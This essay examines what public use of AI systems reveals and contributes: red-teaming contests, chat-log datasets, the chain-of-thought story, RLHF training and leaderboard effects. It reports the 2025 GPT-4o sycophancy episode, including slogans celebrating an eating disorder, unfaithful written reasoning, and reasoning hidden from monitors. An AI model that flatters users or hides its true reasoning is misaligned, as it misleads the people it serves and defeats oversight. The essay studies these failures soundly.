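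A small group of testers working in several languages can also reveal differences that English-only testing would miss, however many people took part. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited just over 80 testers from 14 countries to extract hidden information from simulated apps, first in English and then in a language of their own region. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attempts into four categories. In one, 53% of attempts succeeded in regional languages and 22% in English. Two others showed smaller differences in the same direction, one of only a percentage point. In the fourth, attempts succeeded more often in English, at 38% against 26%. The Vietnamese testers solved their easy puzzles within half an hour, but their approach did not work nearly as well on apps in other regional languages.

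Taking part has also become harder. When Gray Swan opened its site in September 2024, clever amateurs could usually get past the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have since made their models much more robust, and that attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. He says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The community still has around 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep them interested. A contest that opened in October 2026 offered $300,000, more than seven times the prize money of the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the relaunched site includes training for beginners. Fredrikson's business depends on demand for human testers, so his admission that there are fewer suitable people is fairly credible.

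### What ordinary conversations can show

Contests attract people who are trying to break the models, so researchers need records of normal use to learn what happens to everyone else. Researchers can use two large collections of such records.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, contains one million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. The conversations come from websites where visitors could try chatbots for free and compare their answers. OpenAI's moderation software, which labels text in categories such as sexual, violent or hateful, flagged about 5% of them. Models released without safety measures tended to produce flagged text more often, but users sometimes got it from the best-protected commercial models too.

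Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected about a million conversations for WildChat (2024) by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. Automatic filters marked roughly a tenth of users' messages and a smaller share of the replies as toxic.

Neither figure is a good estimate for ChatGPT. WildChat didn't require an account, which must have appealed to people who wanted to stay anonymous, and LMSYS drew people who enjoy comparing chatbots. The filters also make mistakes, and a nasty message isn't necessarily dangerous. The collections are better suited to finding examples. A researcher can search them for a type of failure, read the complete exchange and publish it so that others can check it, which makes them far more useful than screenshots.

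A million conversations may sound like plenty, but some failures are very rare. Take again one that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations. The formula given earlier for the chance of seeing a failure at least once, which Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, also apply to repeated answers to a single prompt, gives these results:

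| Conversations | Expected number of failures | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | practically certain |

A developer that runs 1,000 tests will probably miss this failure, and its users will then encounter it about 10,000 times in their first billion conversations. If one case in a hundred does serious harm, about 100 people will be seriously harmed. The table assumes that conversations are independent, so a set of similar tests is less likely to find the failure than these figures suggest.

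However, a company can have 10,000 examples in its archive without knowing about them. Suppose a program searches the billion conversations, catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags only one normal conversation in a thousand. It will find 9,000 real cases but also raise about a million false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be genuine. No company has enough staff to read a million conversations, and most users would object if it tried.

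### Counting conversations without reading them

The usual solution is to have a model read the conversations and let researchers see only titles and counts for groups of similar ones. If thousands of users ask a chatbot how to dispute a parking fine, a model first summarises each conversation in one line, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts the summaries into rows of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together. A model then gives each group a title, perhaps "help with appealing parking fines". Finally, the system deletes any group that comes from too few people, since a group of three might identify somebody.

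*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's version of this system and its use on a million conversations with Claude. The system found a network of accounts producing spam to push websites up search results. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and each would have looked like a harmless request for text if read alone. The abuse became visible only when the system grouped many nearly identical requests together. The danger was modest, but a contest would not have found it, because contestants attack a model one conversation at a time.

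The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety filters, and found that the filters were flagging groups of innocent conversations, such as job seekers asking for help with their CVs. Records of ordinary behaviour can therefore also help find filters that block harmless requests, a failure that people hired to attack a model have little reason to notice.

In 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published OpenAI's large study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the four-country study described earlier. They used automatic labels to classify messages from more than a million conversations, and no researcher read the messages. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, much less than the public discussion of AI companions would suggest. But ChatGPT was handling around 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% comes to nearly 50 million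 daily. Whether that is reassuring depends on how the chatbot answers them, which topic labels don't show.

The study's privacy rules also limit what it can show about safety. It excluded deleted conversations, people who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, and accounts that OpenAI had banned for misuse. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they remove many of the cases that would most interest a safety researcher.

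Deleting small groups causes a similar difficulty. A sample of a million conversations should contain about ten cases of our one-in-100,000 failure. If the system hides groups with fewer than, say, 50 people, those ten cases will disappear from the results or be merged into a larger group with a generic title. Anthropic or OpenAI could lower the threshold for an internal safety investigation, with some loss of privacy, or analyse far more conversations. An outside researcher who receives only the published totals can't do either.

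### Consent, and who holds the records

Open collections give outsiders the actual text, which can expose private information. WildChat's users agreed to publication, but people often paste in material about someone else. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues examined WildChat conversations and found identifying information in nearly half of the translation requests. A user who wants a relative's letter translated can hardly consent on the relative's behalf. Automatic removal of names helps, but a detailed story can still identify someone.

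Consent is even weaker when a company studies its own customers. Most users have presumably never read the terms that allow this, and those terms may also let the company train its next model on the same chat records.

Developers hold nearly all of the records, and outsiders mostly have to trust the results they report. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. No contest or open collection could have supplied this valuable estimate, but it depends on the company's own definition and software, and the company decided when to publish it. An assessor working inside the company might be able to check such a number. University researchers can use the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, but it ends in August 2023 and so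 contains nothing about agents that read people's email.

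## Do techniques found by users make models more capable?

People who reword requests to make a chatbot fail sometimes find wordings that improve its answers. The best-known example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Players of a computer game were using it in July 2020, a year and a half before Google researchers published it, and developers now train their strongest models to work this way. It is probably the strongest candidate for a user discovery that made AI much more capable. But people who know the history well disagree about whether the users' discovery made any difference, because the laboratories may already have had the idea.

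### Why written steps help

GPT-3 and similar models do a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token they write, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *NN Inner Monologue* describes this as using the output as working memory, since the model has nowhere else to keep an intermediate result. Its author, Gwern, is a pseudonymous writer who experimented with GPT-3 from its first weeks and has kept the most detailed record of this technique.

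Suppose someone asks a model for 37 × 28 and wants only the answer. The model has to begin with the first digit, but that digit depends on whether the total reaches 1,000. To get it right, the model must do more or less the whole multiplication before it writes anything. GPT-3 got most problems of this kind wrong. Now suppose the prompt leads the model to write out its working:

- 37 × 20 = 740
- 37 × 8 = 296
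- 740 + 296 = 1,036

By the last line, 740 and 296 are already in the model's input, so only an addition remains.

Gwern suspects that models don't show their working unasked because people rarely do so in the text that models learn to imitate. A user can make it more likely by including a few solved examples, asking for an explanation, or setting up a scene in which one character teaches another.

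More steps also mean more chances to go wrong, and one mistake usually spoils everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

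Breaking up a problem therefore helps only if it makes each step much easier. In the five-step case, Gwern says a model that answers directly might need to be more than ten times bigger to get the same improvement, from 59% to 95%. The same arithmetic explains why the technique did little for small models, which made too many mistakes even on easy steps.

### From a computer game to a Google paper

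AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In mid-2020 OpenAI was choosing its API customers from a waiting list, but the game's makers already had access, so anyone who paid for Dragon, the better version of the game, was using GPT-3. One player put the price at about $5 a month. Because the game was popular, it made GPT-3 close to generally available despite the restricted release.

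Some people playing story games with GPT-3 discovered that it could often solve a sum it had just failed if a character in the story worked through it step by step. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists discussions of this from July 2020 on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Other people posted similar findings on Twitter that month, and one GPT-3 user got better results by having the model add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Many of the players were presumably just enjoying a game when their ordinary use turned into probing the model.

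*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) contains some of the earliest detailed examples of techniques found by users. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, Zach Robertson used two separate sessions of AI Dungeon, one to split the first number off the list and the other to keep a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were correct: 9, 12, 16 and 21.

His examples also show how unreliable the method was. In other attempts, GPT-3 gave 5 as the sum of 0 and 4, and 1241 as the sum of 115 and 23. One reader with a paid account could not get results nearly as good. Another reader recommended giving the model several examples and regenerating each answer until a good one appeared. Someone who does that supplies part of the ability, because they have to recognise the right answer.

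Users improved GPT-3's results in other ways too. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's evaluation, but better prompts raised its score to over 70%, according to Gwern. Reynolds and McDonell found that OpenAI had also underestimated how well GPT-3 could translate French. OpenAI's prompt with ten worked examples did worse than a prompt that only labelled each language, apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue.

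None of these prompts changed the model's weights. They drew out abilities it already had, which people in the field call a capability overhang. The distinction hardly matters to someone who just needs the model to solve a problem, but it does matter to anyone estimating risk. Although a good answer proves that a model can do something, a bad one may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

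Academic work followed in 2021, when OpenAI researchers trained a system to solve school mathematics problems using solutions with the working written out. It scored 55% on a sample where children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Another group had models write intermediate calculations on what it called a scratchpad. In January 2022 the Google paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* gave the technique its usual name. PaLM, a much larger model that Google announced that April, solved about 18% of a standard set of school mathematics problems with ordinary prompts and about 57% when given eight worked examples that included the steps.

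In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the software developer and researcher Andy Matuschak points out that the Google paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so a released model had turned out to be much more capable than people thought. The lesson he draws for safety is that developers may be unable to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before releasing it. I think the lesson holds, but the 19 months are misleading. Players found the effect in less than two months, and the rest of that time passed before a formal paper on it appeared.

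### When developers began to train for it

Training can improve the reasoning steps a model writes, while a prompt can only encourage the model to write them. In a common method, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is known, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that reached that answer. Over many problems, it learns habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach.

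Gwern writes that by 2023 developers commonly trained models on step-by-step text written by other models, with large gains. OpenAI released o1, its first model specially trained to reason at length, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt.

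Models still depend on writing out their reasoning. A 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues estimated that, without written steps, the leading models succeed about half the time on problems that take a person three minutes. Models that are allowed to write out their reasoning can do tasks that take people far longer.

Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, brought the story to a wider audience in April 2026. He argues that AI companies advertise "reasoning" but are just copying a trick that gamers on 4chan invented. According to Lara Translate's summary of his article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, he thinks steps help because they add context, much as a detailed question gets a better answer than a vague one.

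That can't be the whole explanation, because the user never supplied the 740 in the multiplication above, so the model had to calculate it. "Just copying" is also too strong a description of o1 and its successors. The players found that steps help, but they couldn't train a model to produce good ones, and that training is a large part of what makes today's reasoning models so capable.

### Would the laboratories have thought of it anyway?

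In February 2023, Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which opposed the practice of drawing out new capabilities to help safety. Its main historical example was chain of thought. Conjecture said that the idea had taken a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, that this slow spread had "drastically slowed down progress", and that laboratories began training models to use the idea once it was public.

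Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until early 2021, disagreed in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He doubted that the idea of having models write out their steps came from AI Dungeon. He said anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it, and that people inside the laboratories had often discussed it. He thought it caught on around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI.

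Christiano added details later that year in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which argues that the benefits of publishing such information outweigh the harm from faster progress. OpenAI had discussed chain of thought internally before it trained GPT-3, and several people outside the company discovered it independently within two months of the model's release. Christiano attributes its slow spread to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well.

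Conjecture replied that various people had told them the AI Dungeon story, and that the idea really had been kept from spreading. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why they believed the delay had slowed progress drastically. They named PaLM as a model that had benefited and said that more impressive models also speed up progress indirectly by attracting customers and investment, but they gave no estimate of the time involved.

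The gap between the 4chan threads and Google's paper was 18 months, which is less than "a few years". The idea is also older than GPT-3. Christiano proposed in 2016 that future AI systems should tackle hard problems by breaking them into steps, and in 2017 researchers were training a program to explain its solutions to algebra problems. Robertson called his own idea unoriginal. But Christiano's most important claim, about the discussions inside OpenAI, rests on his word. He was well placed to know, but Conjecture's post partly attacked his views, and OpenAI has not published records that would settle it.

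Dated records would be the best evidence. If OpenAI staff wrote messages in early 2020 about asking a model to show its working, the players didn't give the company the idea. If the Google team first tried it after reading about AI Dungeon, Conjecture's account becomes much stronger. Somebody could also ask the researchers who published the 2021 and 2022 papers where they got the idea, and check their answers against old emails.

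Another useful test would be to run prompts from 2022 on the July 2020 version of GPT-3. A large improvement would mean developers went without a valuable technique for 18 months because it spread slowly, and a small one would support Christiano. Robertson's wrong sums suggest a small or erratic improvement, though an amateur's prompts are a poor guide to what a research team could have done.

Gwern writes that the trick seems to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and when OpenAI announced it, no other neural network was a tenth as large. So in the summer of 2020, a rival laboratory that read the 4chan threads probably had no model on which the trick would work. OpenAI had such a model and, according to Christiano, already knew about the trick.

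The reasoning models released since 2024 support part of each side's argument. In 2023 Christiano asked what significant improvement had come from training models to use chain of thought, and pointed out that it wasn't part of ChatGPT. Reasoning models are now a clear example of such an improvement, so Conjecture was right that the technique would matter a great deal. Yet o1 appeared more than two and a half years after Google's paper. If the main obstacle had been a lack of public knowledge, I would have expected reasoning models sooner. Developers presumably also needed stronger base models, a reliable way to reward good reasoning and more computing power, none of which AI Dungeon's players could supply.

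I find Christiano's account more convincing. No individual player mattered much, since others discovered chain of thought within weeks. The 2021 research suggests that the technique would have reached the public at about the same time, or some months later at most, even if nobody outside the laboratories had used GPT-3. The players' discovery, though remarkable, probably did little to make models more capable than they would otherwise have been.

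This conclusion may not apply to every technique. Writing out the steps of a calculation is an obvious thing to try, but developers could take much longer to discover a technique unlike anything in earlier research. A user who published such a technique would make a bigger difference.

### Programs that let a model act

In 2022 and 2023, hobbyists and small teams began to extend the same idea from calculation to action. LangChain, which Harrison Chase released in October 2022, is a kit of components for connecting a language model to documents, search engines and other software. AutoGPT followed in March 2023. The user types in a goal, such as comparing the prices of five pairs of headphones, and the program queries a model for the first step. It carries out that step, perhaps a web search, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt serves as working memory, as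 it does in multiplication.

Both projects became extremely popular with programmers, but Christiano judged in mid-2023 that they had caught on before they worked. One reason, shown in the table above, is that a task that needs 20 actions in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right, will succeed only about one time in eight. A program can recover from some mistakes if it detects them, but the models of 2023 often failed to do so. No arrangement of prompts could make up for that, and agents became more dependable mainly as the models inside them improved.

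It's hard to show that the large developers took up the hobbyists' work. They now sell agents that run in a similar loop, but they had also started early. In 2020, Sharif Shameem, a programmer with access to GPT-3, demonstrated a way to have it control a web browser. OpenAI published WebGPT, a model trained to search the web and quote what it found, in December 2021, well before LangChain or AutoGPT existed. Christiano says that people had explored such tools several times independently, so we can't infer much from the order of events about who influenced whom. AutoGPT may have persuaded companies that customers wanted agents, which would have affected demand more than technique. Christiano also expected general tricks of this kind to matter less than the tedious work of adapting a model to a particular business.

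### Reasoning that people can read

Chain of thought also helped safety researchers. When a model writes out its steps, a person or another program can search them for mistakes, or for signs that the model is about to do something its user would not want. Without those steps, researchers have only the answer and a mass of internal numbers that are very hard to interpret.

Christiano considers it a strong point in favour of agents like AutoGPT that people can understand their separate steps and intervene between them, and that the agents can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thinks a weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers. He was tentatively willing to say that progress on such agents was good for safety overall, but he advised against speeding it up for that reason.

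However, a model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Someone checking only the text would have seen a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Written reasoning is probably more trustworthy on long problems, where a model needs it to make progress. Woodruff and colleagues' three-minute figure suggests that these problems include most of the tasks where a mistake or a deception could do serious damage.

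Developers may not keep this advantage. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), the news site TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which alarmed safety experts. A model of this type can repeat part of its internal calculation before it writes a token, so it can do more thinking without putting it into words. In our example, it might work out the 740 and the 296 without writing either down. If that proves cheaper or more effective than written steps, companies will have a commercial reason to move away from readable reasoning.

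## Does public use give developers better training data?

Users can make a model stronger without discovering anything about it. Developers can learn from users' questions what people want from a chatbot, and from their reactions which answers they like. Developers use these reactions, called preference data, to adjust a model after its main training. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and later with ChatGPT.

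### How a choice between two answers trains a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method with three steps. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. Next, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model saves a lot of labour because it can score any number of answers without people reading them.

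The reward model turns two rewards into a prediction with the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose someone asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Answer A suggests hardening the wax with ice and scraping it off, and answer B is mostly about the history of candles. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 82%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards would not change the result.

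For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.20 if the person picks A and 1.70 if they pick the history of candles. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the average penalty as small as possible.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained heavily to maximise its score may learn to write text that scores well but that people dislike. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give the answer than it was after the first step of training. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more likely loses 0.23 points.

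### What users contributed to InstructGPT

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into a web page for trying out early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI showed them a recurring notice that it might train on what they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts from customers' finished products, removed personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each customer.

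The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers. About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. That gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The contractors judged the answers by following OpenAI's instructions, so customers supplied most of the prompts but did none of the ranking.

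The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Even the largest model's final training run took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

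Knowing what its customers wanted apparently helped OpenAI a good deal in training InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public datasets, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Public datasets tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, such as sorting text into categories or answering factual questions. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

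The comparison isn't a fair test, though, because InstructGPT had also gone through the ranking steps and the other models hadn't. A fairer comparison is with the model OpenAI had after the first step, which had learned only from written examples. Contractors wrote almost nine-tenths of the prompts in those examples, sometimes basing them on uses people had described when they applied for access. That model already did slightly better than the ones trained on public datasets. So a developer with no customers could have achieved some of the improvement by guessing what customers would ask, and the rest required prompts from only a few thousand customers.

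### Why this was both alignment and capability work

InstructGPT was clearly better aligned than GPT-3. It also made things up about half as often (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

Whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 depends on how strictly one uses the word. The extra training probably gave the model few abilities that GPT-3 lacked, and at first it lowered scores on several standard tests of reading and translation, though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of the loss. But InstructGPT could do from a simple request what GPT-3 often needed a skilfully written prompt to do. For customers, that was a bigger improvement than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI had found a cheap way to turn a capability overhang into a product that more people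 wanted, which also brings in more revenue.

A model that is better at following instructions can also do more harm. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3, but when the prompt asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues thought this readiness to follow harmful instructions was perhaps the model's greatest limitation. Developers have since trained models to decline such requests, but customers are less likely to reward this kind of alignment work with higher ratings.

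### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed in unusual detail. The update included fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, among other changes. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of reward. Until then, the reward had depended on criteria such as whether answers were correct, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models.

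Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the safety tests mostly concerned people who set out to do harm. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

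People soon complained that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost anything they wrote. Some tested how far it would go. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for slogans celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI itself said the model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a very large number of people could have used the flattering version in those few days.

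OpenAI's first explanation, which a member of its forum reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account added that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It described this as an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery went away, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor to the failure.

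The formula shows how a mild liking for praise could have such a large effect. Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equally good, users choose the flattering one 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this will score the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher. If the language model starts out equally likely to write either answer, β is 0.1 and training continues until the reward can't rise any further, the flattering answer becomes e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The model then chooses flattery 88% of the time, although users chose it only 55% of the time. Other parts of the reward normally counteract this, but OpenAI thinks the update had weakened them.

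Public feedback therefore probably helped cause the failure, and it certainly helped expose it. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer just after reading it. The complaints came from people who had noticed a pattern over several conversations or compared their own conversations with other people's. Before the launch, OpenAI had collected plenty of feedback on single answers but very little on patterns across conversations.

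OpenAI may not have needed hundreds of millions of users to find the problem. Its own expert testers had nearly found it with far fewer conversations. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates first and comment on them directly. A few thousand such volunteers would quite possibly have caught this problem.

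### What companies gained from public votes

Companies can also learn from people who are not their customers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website opened in 2023 and now called Arena, see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote on which is better. The site ranks the models with essentially the formula above, except that each model has a single score for all its answers. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported a total of 50 million votes.

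In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models and concluded that a few large developers had gained far more from the votes than anyone else. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. The large developers' models appeared more often, and a developer that hosted its own model saw every prompt the model received. If another company hosted the model, its developer could request only a fifth of the data involving it.

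To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with a similar-sized model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. A version of GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

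| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Meta's model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins more than doubled, while knowledge fell very slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on Arena data learn to do well on Arena without becoming better in general. That may go a little too far, because Arena conversations are unlikely to teach a model much chemistry or law, and a model can give more helpful answers without knowing more. Still, the data clearly fitted the models to a particular audience. In one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Also, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so a developer with recent data already has some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next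 month.

The site's organisers disputed much of this. They pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed list of prompts and a model as the judge, so the doubling doesn't show that human voters would also prefer the trained model's answers. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results closely match Arena's rankings. But the objection is fair, since a test that ranks ordinary models correctly can mislead about a model trained on very similar prompts. The training probably does raise scores on the live site, but by less than on ArenaHard, and nobody has measured the gain.

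The two sides also argued about private testing. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it had 27 unnamed versions on the site. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best is partly choosing the luckiest. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena calculated that the benefit is small, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. On the site's chess-style scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the votes. Arena added that any developer may test several versions. Willison had been disappointed that Arena's first replies, on Twitter, didn't address the problem of choosing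 the best of many scores.

Private testing also lets a company find out which version of an unfinished model people like and develop that one further. Arena considers this an advantage, since it helps developers identify their best models. Llama 4 is a less encouraging example, because the votes helped Meta produce a model that did well with voters but was not the one the public could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters.

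Both sides have a commercial interest. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. That income shows that developers value the public's judgement, though they are paying for evaluation, not necessarily for training data. Arena's rules of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow several private versions and state that Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

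### What the companies may train on

Developers' own products give them far more conversations than Arena does. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four appeared to train on children's chats as well.

Until September 2025, Anthropic was more restrictive and trained on a user's chats only if the user had opted in. Since then, users have had to opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic presented the change as giving people a choice. Existing users who had not chosen by 8 October could not continue using Claude until they did. The new terms cover the free version and personal subscriptions, including work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They exclude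 business, government and education customers, and software that uses Claude through the API.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in the summer of 2026, allows training on saved chats with the Gemini chatbot while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Turning the setting off keeps future chats out of training, with the exceptions in this table.

| Company | How users keep new chats out of training | Limits |
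|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opt out, or use Temporary Chat | Rating an answer can still bring in the whole conversation |
| Anthropic | Switch off model training | Anthropic keeps any feedback for five years |
| Google | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | With Keep Activity off, sending feedback brings in up to 24 hours of chats |

Opting out of training mainly affects future data use. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but a company can't easily remove what a finished model has already learned from old ones. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in later training. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes them, and its settings don't stop it from anonymising chats and using that data to improve its services.

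Opting out of training gives a user more privacy but makes practically no difference to what the next model can do, because one person's chats are a tiny fraction of those a company gets from hundreds of millions of users.

### How much do users' chats matter in 2026?

Developers now have two strong alternatives to user data. One is synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. The other is tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. A user's thumbs-up adds little when a program can check the answer. Much of reasoning models' skill comes from training on checkable tasks, so the abilities that most worry people about dangerous AI probably depend less on users' ratings than a chatbot's conversational style does.

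Even in 2025, users' ratings were one of many inputs to training. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o update that it trains a model first on ideal answers written by "humans or existing models" and then with rewards from a variety of sources. Users' chats can still guide the creation of artificial training data. Singh and colleagues note that a developer can take a small sample of real prompts and have a model write many more like them. The developer then needs thousands of real prompts rather than billions.

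Anthropic's history also suggests that ordinary chats are not essential. For more than two years it trained on consumers' chats only with their express permission, and it still built models that competed with OpenAI's. It did have other sources of human judgement, including paid raters and a share of Arena's data. Its later change of policy suggests that it still expected to gain something from consumers' chats.

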